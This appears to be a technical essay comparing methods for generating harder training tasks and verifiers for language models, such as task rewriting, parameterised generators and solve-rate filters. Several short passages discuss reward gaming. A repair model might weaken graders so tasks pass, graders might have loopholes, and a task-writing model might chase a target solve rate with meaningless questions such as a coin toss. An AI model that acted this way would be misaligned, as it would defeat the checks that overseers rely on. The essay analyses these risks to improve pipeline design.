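Each accepted task becomes the parent of the next attempt, with at most ten attempts and three accepted tasks per seed. For each seed, the pipeline records the changes that worked, the ones it rejected and why, the pass rates, and the mistakes the target models made. The model that proposes changes is given a summary of this record before each new proposal, so it can avoid repeating a failure and focus on what is hard for the target models.

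A second record, kept for the whole run, lists the ideas that have already succeeded on other seeds. A new task that reuses one of them must produce a larger rise in difficulty. Otherwise, a model that found one reliable trick could apply it to every seed.

### How many of the tasks were valid

To test the design, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 65 LiveCodeBench seeds in three ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then judged the accepted problems using Opus 4.7.

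| Version of the method | Seeds with at least one accepted task | Accepted tasks judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement written first | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Full method | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |

The team put all candidates through the three-way check before measuring their difficulty. After this filtering, about one in five of the statement-first problems was still faulty by the judge's figures, compared with about one in forty for the full method. This is the best evidence that the order matters, since it suggests that the same kind of filter lets through more bad tasks when the statement is written first.

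It's less clear how much of the gap comes from the order, because Wu and colleagues don't specify whether the statement-first version kept its memory. If it did, it differs from the full method only in the order of writing, which then accounts for all 18.4 points. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the version that has no memory, and the order accounts for 6.9 points, less than the 11.5 that memory adds.

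The 97.7% is also higher than the full method's validity on LiveCodeBench with other rewriters, which was 89.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro test used fewer seeds and stronger target models. The team tried the two reduced versions only with GPT-5.4-mini, so nobody knows whether the order matters as much with the other rewriters. All of these percentages are based only on a single language model's verdicts.

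### What the experts rated

The team also ran a blind study with six competitive programmers at the level of international olympiads or the top ranks of the competition site Codeforces. The programmers reviewed 100 lineages (each a seed and tasks evolved from it), covering 72 different seeds and 207 evolved problems. They saw the problems in groups of two to four, without knowing which was the seed or which model had written the others, and certified that they hadn't used AI. About two thirds of the problems had two reviewers.

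They found the evolved problems much harder. On a five-point scale, average difficulty rose from 1.83 to 3.21, and the median estimate of a problem's Codeforces rating rose from 1,125 to 2,100. Novelty rose from 2.21 to 3.10. Clarity also rose, from 4.45 to 4.83, which counts against the worry that the problems are harder because they are badly worded. In 95.6% of the lineages, the evolved problems needed at least one category of algorithm that the seed did not.

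The study doesn't provide a human estimate of validity. Wu and colleagues promise validity ratings in their main text, but the full breakdown contains only clarity, novelty, difficulty and diversity. Clarity is a poor substitute for validity because a reader can find a problem clear without learning that its answer key is wrong. The protocol didn't require reviewers to write solutions and run them against the hidden tests.

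In a separate exercise, human evaluators reviewed 90 evolved problems for correctness and meaningfulness, and the team kept 64 for a new benchmark. We can't tell how many of the 26 rejected problems were incorrect, because the team also dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for the models, or that scored too low for quality and novelty, and it doesn't break down the rejections by reason.

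### RST: a plan before the solution

Competitive programming suits this approach unusually well because a task is a short program with exact outputs. Terminal tasks are much less tightly specified. *TRACE*, the method of *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, handles this by having agents explore a task and develop it into a harder one while the system logs what they do. Li and colleagues instead extend a stored solution in Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks (RST), which produced tasks for about five cents each. Its seeds come from TerminalWorld, a dataset built from records of real terminal sessions.

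RST first chooses one of 40 *operators*, each a general way to make a terminal task harder. There are eight in each of five families:

- *environment and runtime*, such as aligning software versions or repairing file permissions;
- *build, test and execution*, such as compiling a package or fixing a failing test;
- *data, files and reports*, such as converting a format or reconciling a list of files with what is on disk;
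- *configuration and stored state*, such as moving data to a new layout or supporting a rollback;
- *diagnosis and audit*, such as finding the cause of an error in the logs.

A program suggests an operator by scanning the seed for features that would suit one, such as an archive, a database or a set of logs, and lowering the score of operators already used often in the batch. A model can then keep that operator or switch to one of up to five alternatives. This constrains the choice more than Evol-Instruct, which picks a prompt at random.

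Next, the model writes a plan that states which of the seed task's behaviours the rewrite must preserve, what the new requirement is, which files the solver should produce, and what the grader will check. The plan also lists shortcuts the grader must reject and separates what the instruction has to mention from what the solver can find in the workspace. The pipeline rejects plans that make only cosmetic changes or that put necessary information only in the private tests.

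The plan includes a one-sentence goal for the user, so RST isn't purely a solution-first method. The full instruction comes last, but the plan states its purpose before the model writes any code.

The model then extends the reference solution. In the main account of the method, it next changes the environment, then the grader, and finally the instruction. In the more detailed appendix, it changes the environment after the instruction, and only if the new task requires it. In both versions, the solution comes first and the grader comes before the instruction.

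In the seed task of one lineage, the solver has to run a comparison tool on two fixed pairs of data files in three output formats, producing six reports. After one rewrite, the comparisons are listed in a configuration file, and the solver has to read the file, run every comparison in it, and also write a validation report. The reference solution grew from 10 lines to 66.

The model writes the instruction from the solution and a checklist of what the grader tests, minus the details already in the workspace. The target length is about 80 to 130 words, and a program rejects anything over 180. Li and colleagues want short instructions because they think a long list of file paths and formats encourages agents to satisfy the listed checks instead of doing the task. This is a sensible worry, but the solver must then find each omitted detail and recognise it as a requirement.

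### Sandbox validation and repair

Before running anything, RST checks each rewrite mechanically. The rewrite must change at least three files, including at least eight lines of the solution and twelve of the grader. These thresholds are meant to exclude superficial rewrites, and Li and colleagues don't treat them as measures of difficulty. Other checks look for missing files and for outputs that the grader expects but nothing in the task produces.

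The pipeline then checks oracle validity by running the reference solution and the grader once in a fresh sandbox. If the grader doesn't award full marks, a model may read the logs and try to repair the task up to twice. It can edit the solution, grader, instruction and environment, but it is told not to weaken the grader's meaningful checks just to pass. The repaired task has to go through the sandbox again.

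Allowing the model to repair the grader is risky but hard to avoid. Sometimes the solution is right and the test is wrong, so forbidding changes to tests would mean discarding good tasks. The logs can show that the solution and the test disagree, but deciding which one to change requires some idea of what the task was for, which the written plan provides.

### The two-by-two experiment

In a small pilot, Li and colleagues tested whether to write the instruction or the solution first, and whether to start each round from the original seeds or from the tasks accepted in the previous round. All four combinations used the same model, operators, checks and repair budget. The figures are the average share of candidates that passed executable validation over three rounds.

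| | Original seeds each round | Previous round's tasks as seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 41.8% | 55.0% |
| Solution first | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Writing the solution first added 24.1 points when every round began from the original seeds and 19.1 when each round began from the previous round's accepted tasks. Reusing accepted tasks added 13.2 points without writing the solution first and 8.2 with it. Li and colleagues suggest that accepted tasks have a structure that is easier to extend. Selection could also explain this gain, since the seeds that the pipeline handles badly drop out after the first round.

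The numbers are noisy. Some individual results match fractions with small denominators (46.7% is 7 out of 15, and 68.8% is 11 out of 16), so each may rest on only about fifteen candidates. If all the results did, each three-round average would have a standard error of about 7 points. With that much error, the effect of writing the solution first would probably still be real, but the 8.2-point gain from reusing tasks could easily be chance.

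A bigger problem is that the pilot passed any candidate whose reference solution satisfied its grader. In the solution-first versions, the model wrote the grader to fit an existing solution, so a higher pass rate is not very surprising. It shows that the solution and grader agree more often, but not that a solver can work out from the instruction what the grader checks for.

Another comparison by Li and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They took tasks that had passed the pipeline and were made with a single rewrite, either instruction-first or solution-first. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the tasks from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and a third settled disagreements. Among the best 40 tasks of each kind, the average was 4.59 for instruction-first and 4.63 for solution-first. The solution-first tasks scored slightly higher on how well the instruction matched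 the grader (4.71 against 4.61) and slightly lower on whether the instruction was self-contained (4.50 against 4.56).

These differences are tiny. If they reflect the whole pool, writing the solution first mostly saves money. Raising the pass rate from 41.8% to 65.9% cuts the number of candidates needed for each accepted task from about 2.4 to about 1.5. At five cents a task, that saving helps but is a weak reason to choose one method over the other.

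The *BenchEvolver* figures point to a larger benefit, because they show a gap in validity among tasks that had already passed the checks. They are probably the better guide, because averaging the best 40 tasks from each source hides the worst tasks, which are the ones that harm training. But the two projects work in different domains with different checks, so both results may be right.

### What a working solution proves

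A reference solution proves that a solver who already knows the solution can pass the task. The solver in training knows only the instruction and whatever is in the workspace, so it may be unable to solve a task that is called "solvable by construction."

Writing the instruction last does not prevent hidden requirements. If the solution writes dates as 07/10/2026 and the grader accepts only that format, a solver who is asked only for a dated report may well write 2026-10-07 and fail. Writing the solution first could even make this mistake more likely, because a model that has just read the code may not notice that its instruction omits the date format.

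*BenchEvolver* partly addresses this by using a brute-force solver and output oracle in place of a stranger's blind attempt. RST's acceptance test has no equivalent. It runs the reference solution and compares the files with one another. Where the information is available, RST favors seeds that some model has solved, but a new task can still enter the pool without any blind attempt.

The stand-in is also much weaker in *BenchEvolver*'s second domain, SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks where brute force rarely works. A model writes up to three solutions from the statement alone, and the statement passes if the best one passes at least half of the hidden tests. But when the pipeline measures difficulty, an attempt has to pass *all* of them. A task could therefore omit a convention that decides half its tests, pass the check for completeness, and then count as hard because of the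 omission, though the final judge might catch it. Wu and colleagues present the check as a way to detect gaps in the statement, not as proof that the science is right, and they acknowledge that a model checking its own work may share the reference's blind spots.

One of their printed examples could have a gap of this kind. It asks for the largest CHSH Bell value that any pair of qubits in a quantum state can reach. The CHSH value measures how strongly measurements on two particles are correlated, and a value above 2 rules out a class of classical explanations. Physicists often calculate the maximum with a formula that considers only spin measurements. If a solver also allows measurements whose result is fixed in advance, every state reaches at least 2. For the three-qubit W state, the formula gives about 1.89 and the broader definition gives 2.

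The task as printed doesn't specify which measurements count, and its two sample tests give the same results either way. A reference solution that uses the formula would pass a hidden test on the W state, as would any solver that happened to use it, but a solver that took "largest attainable" literally would fail. One extra clause in the statement would fix this, but the model writing it would first have to detect that the code depends on a choice of which measurements count.

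### Where the purpose of the new task comes from

An instruction written from a solution describes what the solution does, which may not be anything the designer wanted. In the *BenchEvolver* prompts, Wu and colleagues tell the model not to stay close to the original wording or story when it changes a solution. When it writes the statement, they tell it to claim no more than the code supports, so if the code handles only a simpler version of the problem, the statement must describe that version. This rule helps keep the statement consistent with the code, but it also means that a limitation of the code can become part of the task.

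Another SciCode example shows the same effect. The seed task is to simulate a swinging pendulum with a standard numerical method. In the evolved task, the solver must recover unknown starting conditions and parameters from a few observations, which is a natural and useful problem. But the solver must also use a particular fitting procedure, method of estimating derivatives and search rule, and the function has optional settings for the details of that procedure. A scientist with such data would normally want good estimates and might not care how the program found them, but the instruction specifies the procedure because the solution uses it.

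As with *VeriEvol*, this may not matter much if the aim is broad practice. The expert ratings and the training gains that Wu and colleagues report suggest that their problems were useful. But *Make Benchmarks Live Again* warns that simply making tasks harder can move a benchmark towards abilities it was never meant to measure, and proposes keeping the seed benchmark's domain and list of skills fixed while the tasks change.

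RST does more than *BenchEvolver* to protect the seed's purpose, because its plan has to identify the original behaviour that the rewrite will preserve. Later steps can refer to this written record, but a model infers the behaviour from the seed's files. The plan's template also shapes the new task's purpose, because it requires five stages (inspecting, deriving, executing, validating and finalising), each with a file or state that the grader can observe. The comparison task from earlier kept its original job of generating reports but gained a validation report, probably because the template had a place for one.

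## The case for raising difficulty by parameters in a fixed program

Filtering rewrites and changing the solution first both rely on a language model to word every new task. Other developers avoid rewording altogether. They write a problem generator and a grader once, as programs, and make the problems harder by raising a number that the generator takes as input. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of over 100 such generators. RLVE also raises the difficulty automatically as the model improves.

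### How RLVE works

In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues define an environment as three parts:

- a *template*, the text of the problem with slots for the details;
- a *generator*, which takes a difficulty level *d* and draws random values to fill the slots;
- a *grader*, which scores an answer using the same values.

The level *d* is a whole number that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order, and the list has roughly 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers. That gives about 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20.

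The meaning of *d* differs between environments, but all of them are designed so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, a solver who can sort 21 numbers can sort 20 by adding a number smaller than all the others, sorting the list, and removing the added number.

Many of the generators also work backwards from an answer. To set an integration problem, the program makes up a function, differentiates it, and gives the solver the derivative to integrate. The grader differentiates the solver's answer and checks that the result matches the given derivative, so neither the generator nor the grader has to compute an integral.

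Training starts at level 0 in every environment. The program draws problems evenly from a window of levels and tracks the model's accuracy at the highest one. When that accuracy reaches 90% over enough attempts, the top of the window moves up one level. The window is at most four levels wide, so a model whose highest level is 7 works on levels 4 to 7. Each environment keeps its own window because levels aren't comparable across environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest levels ranged from 0 to 12.

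Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand and used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after over 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. About 1,100 more GPU hours with their method, RLVE, raised the model's average score across six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, whereas 3,600 more hours of the original training raised it by 0.49. This is a good result, though for a small model.

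Zeng and colleagues treat environments such as list sorting as exercises. A program sorts lists better than a language model does, but the model can still learn from the practice, much as a child learns long multiplication despite owning a calculator. The designer's intent is to give the model practice in general reasoning, and almost any well-posed problem can serve that purpose.

### What stays fixed and what can still go wrong

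Raising the difficulty *d* changes only the values in the slots. The instruction can't gain a new condition, and the grading rule stays as its programmer wrote it. But wording that is clear with some values can be ambiguous with others.

Suppose a programmer turned the fog bank problem into a template. The fog starts at 0.25 miles per minute, its speed "decreases uniformly" to a final value by the far edge of the city, and higher difficulty levels lower that final value. The quoted phrase could mean that the speed falls steadily per minute or per mile. At an easy setting, with a final speed of 0.24, both readings give a crossing time of 294 minutes to the nearest minute. With a final speed of 0.025, they give 524 and 737 minutes, respectively. Someone who checked the template at the easy setting would find nothing wrong, but the same wording would produce two different answers at harder settings.

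Some values make a problem degenerate. One RLVE environment asks for the *x* that minimises a polynomial *f*, and scores the answer *x*₀ against the true minimum *x*₀′ and a simple reference point such as *x* = 0:

$$\left(\frac{f(x_{\text{ref}}) - f(x_0)}{f(x_{\text{ref}}) - f(x_0')}\right)^5$$

If the polynomial is *x*² and the reference point is 0, the reference is already the minimum and the formula divides by zero. A programmer can easily add a special case for this, but must anticipate the problem. *SCALER* (2026), a method that turns programming problems into environments, runs the generator several times at one setting and compares the correct answers. This check would expose a generator that keeps producing the same answer.

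Other problems only get longer as the parameters increase. Sorting 20 numbers takes more care than sorting 8, but no new idea. By contrast, *BenchEvolver* changed a problem from using differences to using XOR, which made the old method fail. RLVE's design rule ensures that harder problems contain the easier ones, but not that they require anything else.

A fixed grader also keeps the compromises its designer made. In an environment that asks for the exact number of permutations with a certain property, RLVE computes the reward by dividing the smaller of the true and given answers by the larger and raising the result to the tenth power. An answer of 95 when the true count is 100 gets about 0.6. This partial credit may help a model that is still learning, but it rewards estimates when the instruction asks for an exact count.

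Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *VeRA* of how much safer it is to change only the values. They had a language model turn benchmark maths problems into templates, generators and answer programs. Experts audited 209 new problems that kept the original computation and found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. When the model modified problems to make them harder, only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates passed the first audit.

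This comparison favours fixed programs, but less than it seems to. The 209 clean problems were not designed to be harder than their seeds, and each program had to reproduce a known answer before use. Cheng and colleagues count changing the generator's range of values as one way to make a problem harder, so the group with more errors includes some problems made harder by changing parameters. One kind of error they found in that group was a range that passed the automatic checks but made the problem trivial.

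### Letting a model write the program

Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert time. Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier models write them, but found it hard to get unambiguous templates, reliable generators and graders that could handle varied answers. Two later projects also try this, with more checking.

In *ReSyn*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topic keywords, such as "graph coloring", and asked for eight environments per keyword. In one of these environments, the solver must find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. At difficulty level *d*, the grid has *d* + 2 squares on each side, so there are 6 possible paths at level 1 and 924 at level 5.

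A model then judges the code and reads sample questions at each of five levels to look for ambiguity, missing information and loopholes. Environments that fail are revised and reviewed again. Finally, the pipeline keeps only environments where the solve rate falls significantly as *d* rises. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived. The flaw in the fog bank template could let it pass this last test, because ambiguity that grows with *d* can also lower the solve rate.

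Training on these environments raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On a harder successor, its score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. When Claude wrote the answers directly instead of writing code to check them, the trained model scored only 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, though scores on the harder benchmark barely differed. He and colleagues acknowledge that some graders may be wrong and argue only that a model makes fewer mistakes writing a grader than writing solutions.

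*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoEnv, a method in which the model in training writes its own environments, starting from ten examples. This can only work if the model can write a program that grades problems it can't reliably solve, a condition Shi and colleagues call *solve–verify asymmetry*. The condition can hold in two ways. Some procedures, such as tracing routes through a large network, are short to write as code but hard to carry out in prose. In other tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Given the numbers 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13, a solver has to search for some that add up to 21, but a grader checking the answer "8 and 13" only has to add them.

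Each new environment goes through five mechanical checks:

1. The code parses and has the required parts.
2. It runs at several difficulty levels.
3. The same random starting value always gives the same problem and answer.
4. Different starting values and levels give different problems.
5. The grader accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones.

The model then reviews the code three times alongside sample problems, and a single objection is enough to reject the code. The environment must also differ from earlier ones, and the model must solve some but not all of up to eight sample problems.

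Even a correct program can have a poor difficulty setting. Shi and colleagues give an illustrative version of the adding-up task that, at level *d*, draws 8 + 4*d* numbers between 1 and 50 and picks a target that some of them add up to. At level 0, eight numbers form 255 possible selections with totals up to 400, so a typical target has few solutions. At level 5, 28 numbers form about 268 million selections with totals up to 1,400, an average of over 190,000 selections for each possible total. A solver can probably add numbers until it gets close and then swap one or two, so finding a valid answer may well be easier at level 5 than at level 0.

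### Where drift comes back

A model that writes the program can make the same mistakes as models that rewrite questions. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 79 environments that had passed all five mechanical checks, and it judged 35 of them buggy. The faults they describe include a quick approximate method used in place of an optimal one, and numbers wrongly described as prime.

The three-part review correctly rejected 30 buggy environments, wrongly rejected 5 sound ones and let 4 buggy ones through. These counts add up to 34 buggy environments, one fewer than the stated total. About 9% of the environments it accepted were still faulty according to GPT-5.4, whose verdicts came from a single reading and may be wrong. The strict rule was needed because a single review caught only 12 buggy environments.

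The review was weakest at catching parameters that a generator sets but the template never mentions. If the grader depends on such a parameter, every problem from that environment can have a hidden requirement. A bad generator can therefore spoil thousands of problems, whereas a bad rewrite spoils one task and perhaps its descendants. But people can realistically read 400 programs, which is much harder with RST's tens of thousands of separate tasks.

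In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for hidden requirements more directly. Their agents rewrite the generators and graders themselves, and several independently written programs must agree on each answer. Other agents then receive only the problem text and must reach the same answer by writing their own code. This blind attempt, which RST lacks, should catch most missing information, unless the agents fill the gap with the same assumption as the programs. It requires problems with a single correct answer.

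### The argument over coverage

Developers who let models write the programs complain that hand-made collections cover too little. Such collections offer "limited variation in reasoning patterns", according to He and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues object that most existing methods only vary parameters within fixed templates. Zeng and colleagues agree that variety matters. In their tests, training on 256 environments gave better results on unseen environments than training on 16, 4 or 1. But they prefer to build environments by hand because a model may write incorrect problems or graders.

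He and colleagues tested variety by varying the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 problems. The trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection did best, but 25 environments beat 100, so the choice of environments may matter a lot. Liu and colleagues expanded 400 families of logic problems to 953. The new families were about as hard as the old ones, yet training on 236 problems from them beat training on 236 original problems by an average of 0.8 points on logic and 1.2 on maths.

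Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. EvoEnv raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's average benchmark score from 72.4 to 74.8, while training on RLVE's hand-made environments lowered it to 69.2. This result counts against the view that people should write every environment. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and the baseline is described as "fixed-environment" training, so it is unclear whether its difficulty rose as it is meant to in RLVE.

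Chaining existing environments also adds variety without requiring new programs. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) does this by using the answer to one problem as the input to the next. The chain's final answer is correct if each program computes its own answer correctly.

### Tasks without a number to turn up

A broken software project has no obvious measure of difficulty comparable to the length of a list. A developer could count its files or its bugs, though one subtle bug can be harder to fix than ten typing errors. Zeng and colleagues consider difficulty control an open problem for work that a program can't grade, such as creative writing, and Shi and colleagues make no claims for interactive tool use. For terminal tasks, Wu and colleagues in *Envs-FORGE* have a model rewrite the instruction, files, solution and tests together, which a fixed program was supposed to avoid.

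The grader is also harder to get right in such work, even when a person writes it. *Veritas* examined DeepSWE, a software benchmark with hand-written checks for each of 106 tasks, and found that the checks for 36 tasks gave full marks to the reference fix with one piece removed. These checks have to cover every behaviour the fix was meant to change, whereas a sorting grader has only one list to compare.

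*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for web design. Its program takes a finished page and plants defects in it, such as uneven spacing or poor contrast. The solver must repair the page from a description of the symptoms. The grader checks whether the page again follows the design principle that the defect broke, so any sound repair can pass. Design has no single parameter that sets difficulty, so Choubey and colleagues ran the untrained model on many combinations of defects and ranked the combinations by how often it succeeded. This ranking gives them usable difficulty levels, but it doesn't guarantee, as RLVE does, that a harder problem contains the easier ones.

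Blinded experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60% of comparisons. However, the method depends less on fixed rules as the task becomes more open. When the solver builds a whole page from a brief, scores and comparisons by model judges make up 60% of the reward's weight. The difficulty settings for that task include the number of constraints and conflicts between requirements, so raising them can push a brief towards being impossible to satisfy.

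## Can the solve rate tell a hard task from a broken one?

Many of these pipelines end with the same filter, whichever part of the task they change first. A model attempts the new task several times, and the developers keep the task if some attempts pass and others fail. They do this mainly to avoid wasting training steps, but some also expect the filter to remove broken tasks. If a task contradicts itself or has the wrong answer key, no attempt should pass, so its solve rate *p* would be 0 and the filter would drop it without anyone having to find the fault.

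Checking the solve rate can catch a task that nobody can pass. It doesn't catch broken tasks that models sometimes pass, and it can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is too hard for the model.

### How DéjàQ selects its problems

DéjàQ, the system whose smaller models began rewriting problems in Spanish, relies heavily on this test. The model in training also does the rewriting, so there is no stronger model to catch its mistakes. Röpke and colleagues fill an archive with problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates for grade-school maths questions, and sort them into eight settings, such as personal life, economics and science. While the model trains on problems from the archive, a second process keeps rewriting them. It picks a high-scoring problem and a setting whose problems score poorly, and prompts the model to rewrite the problem for that setting. There are three rewriting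 operators:

- the *setting* operator changes the story but keeps the quantities and the answer;
- the *distractor* operator adds a sentence that has no bearing on the answer;
- the *symbolic* operator changes the reasoning and has the model work out a new answer (the fog bank rewrite came from this one).

The model then attempts the new problem *K* times. If a share *p̂* of the attempts pass, the problem's score is

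$$\hat{l} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})$$

This estimates *learnability*, p(1 − p), which is highest when the model solves a problem half the time. The fraction in front corrects for small samples, which tend to underestimate it. A new problem enters the archive only if it scores higher than one already stored under its setting. Röpke and colleagues expect malformed and unsolvable problems to score low and therefore not to stay in the archive.

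They also added several safeguards because they expected errors to build up. The system is less likely to choose a parent that has been rewritten many times, and it periodically replaces a few archive entries with clean seed problems. It rejects rewrites that are worded too much like their parents. It also lowers stored scores over time, so that a problem the model has since mastered eventually drops out of the archive. Favouring fresh parents and bringing back clean seeds should limit how far a mistake can spread, but none of these safeguards detects mistakes, so detection is left to the learnability score.

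### The relation reversed after training

To test the score as a detector of bad problems, Röpke and colleagues froze the model, so that its ability couldn't change, and ran 100 rounds of rewriting. They estimated each problem's learnability from 100 attempts and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the problem and its answer were correct. They did this with the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with versions that they had already trained using DéjàQ. The shares of invalid problems, each with a margin of about 3 points, were:

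| | Setting operator only | All three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2% | 43.7% |
| After training | 35.7% | 36.6% |

These rates are high for grade-school maths. More than a fifth of the model's problems were invalid even when it only had to change the story and keep the numbers the same.

For the original model, problems with higher learnability scores were less likely to be invalid, as hoped, but for the trained models they were more likely to be invalid. The system favors high-scoring problems both when it fills the archive and when it draws problems for training, so with the trained models it was selecting for invalid ones.

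Röpke and colleagues also observe that learnability decreases among invalid problems, but this is uninformative because of how they plot it. Their curve shows the share of invalid problems that score above each threshold, and for any set of problems that share can only fall as the threshold rises.

They conjecture that the relation reverses because a stronger solver makes it harder to write problems that are both new and correct, so invalid problems make up more of the dataset. Training adds to this difficulty, they suggest, because it rewards the model for solving problems and never for writing good ones. The conjecture fits the setting operator, where the invalid share rose after training. It fits the full set of operators less well, because the relation reversed there even though the invalid share fell.

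There is also some evidence that selection itself contributed. In a separate experiment with chains of rewrites and no selection, the trained models produced fewer invalid problems than the original model, with either set of operators. If the trained models had become worse at writing correct problems, they should have produced more invalid ones in this experiment too.

### Why an ambiguous task can outscore a clear one

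Ambiguity could produce the same reversal through a different mechanism, which Röpke and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a task has two reasonable readings, and only one leads to the answer in the key. If the model takes each reading half the time and reasons perfectly, half of its attempts pass. Then *p* is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25, its maximum. A clear task that the model solves 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A system that keeps the higher-scoring task would replace the clear task with the ambiguous one.

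More generally, let *q* be the share of attempts that take the key's reading, and let *s* be the chance that the model solves the task once it has taken that reading. The solve rate of the ambiguous task is *qs*. If someone repaired the wording so that only the key's reading was possible, the solve rate would be *s*. The ambiguous version scores higher than the repaired one when

$$qs(1-qs) > s(1-s), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

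If the split is even, improving the wording lowers the score whenever the model would solve the repaired task more than two thirds of the time.

The effect depends on how strong the model is. If *s* is 0.4, an evenly ambiguous task scores 0.16 and its repaired version 0.24, so the filter favors the repaired one. If training raises *s* to 0.95, the ambiguous task scores 0.25 and the repaired one about 0.05. Clear tasks score lower as the model masters them, but ambiguous tasks don't, because better reasoning doesn't help the model determine which reading the answer key accepts.

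This can't fully explain the DéjàQ result. The model's average score on the GSM-Symbolic test rose from 88.0% to 94.1% with training, so it was already well above two thirds when the relation was still in the expected direction. Perhaps many of the original model's invalid problems had wrong answer keys that its attempts almost never matched, and these outweighed the ambiguous ones. The experiment doesn't break down the invalid problems by type of fault, so it can't test either idea. GPT-5-mini may also have marked some ambiguous problems as valid because its interpretation happened to match the answer key.

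The derivation also assumes that the model's attempts split between the readings, and often they won't. On the fog bank problem, most attempts would probably assume that the speed falls steadily per minute, so the problem would behave like a clear one. But the same arithmetic applies to faults other than ambiguity. An answer key that contains a common mistake, or a grader with a loophole that half the attempts find, also gives a solve rate near 0.5.

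*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in R-Zero, a system that writes maths questions from scratch instead of rewriting seeds. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to write questions and one to solve them, and rewards the writer most when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer. It has no answer key, so it uses the majority answer as one. Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the attempts agree. Among the fifth-round questions that passed this filter, 27.64% were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

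R-Zero measures whether attempts agree with each other, and DéjàQ measures whether they agree with a stored key, so the two results aren't interchangeable. But filtering for medium difficulty made the data worse in both, and for R-Zero the comparison before and after filtering is direct.

The problem should be worse when developers also train the model that writes the tasks. *RISE* (2026), which trains a model to write questions about images, warns that a writer rewarded only for questions near the solver's limit may produce "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions". *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more formally that when the writer's reward depends on the solve rate, there is a best rate to aim for, and a capable enough writer can reach it in ways that teach the solver nothing useful. For example, a writer could get a solve rate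 of one half by asking for the result of an unseen coin toss, which every solver gets right half the time, however good it is.

One remedy is to check validity before measuring difficulty. Li and colleagues first train the solver to answer "invalid" when it finds a flaw in a question. The solver then attempts each new question nine times, and unless most attempts result in "invalid", the system measures how far the solver's answers agree. *RISE* also checks separately that each question makes sense and that the image is enough to answer it.

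### Choosing a band of pass rates

Developers more often use a band than a ranking, accepting any task whose pass rate falls between a set minimum and maximum. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains models on open-ended questions with grading rubrics, keeps questions with a pass rate of 20 to 50%, partly because questions with very low pass rates were "disproportionately noisy". Removing the filter lowered the score on a benchmark of hard prompts by 6.8 points, and the choice of band mattered less than having one. Bands can help training without keeping out faulty tasks, however. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models check 150 of their synthetic maths problems, all of which the model in training had solved between one and seven times out of eight. For 8% of the problems, all three models rejected the answer. They may be wrong about some of these, but they may also have missed other faulty answers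 because of shared blind spots.

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) shows how a flawed task can fall within its intended solve-rate band. It is a collection of 4,504 tasks in which an agent uses tools to change a database, for example to book appointments. A model writes an easy task and extends it through four harder tiers. The reference solution must raise the grader's score from 0 to 1, and GPT-5-mini then attempts the task 20 times. Its solve rate should be 80 to 100% in the easiest tier, 60 to 80% in the next, and so on down to 0 to 20% in the hardest. The limits don't seem to be strict, since GPT-5-mini averaged 25.1% in the hardest tier.

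In one middle-tier task, a spa client wants three treatments, including "a gentle massage, nothing too hard on the pressure". The database lists a pressure for each massage, and the expected choice is one with light pressure. GPT-5-mini solves the task 55% of the time, within the target band of 40 to 60%. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, solves it 66% of the time, and nearly all of its failures come from choosing a medium-pressure massage known for its gentle, flowing motions. Prime Intellect count this as a mistake, because the model relies on general knowledge instead of the database. It's fair to read "gentle" as light pressure, but a client who asks for "nothing too hard" might well be happy with medium. If so, the task depends on an assumption that the request doesn't state, yet GPT-5-mini's 55% still gives it a learnability of almost 0.25.

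The budget may be another hidden fault. Prime Intellect describe it as 195 dollars, but it is 200 in the client's message. This may be a slip in the write-up, but if the grader enforces the lower figure, a solver that spends 198 dollars fails for a reason it could not have known, and the pass rate alone would not reveal this.

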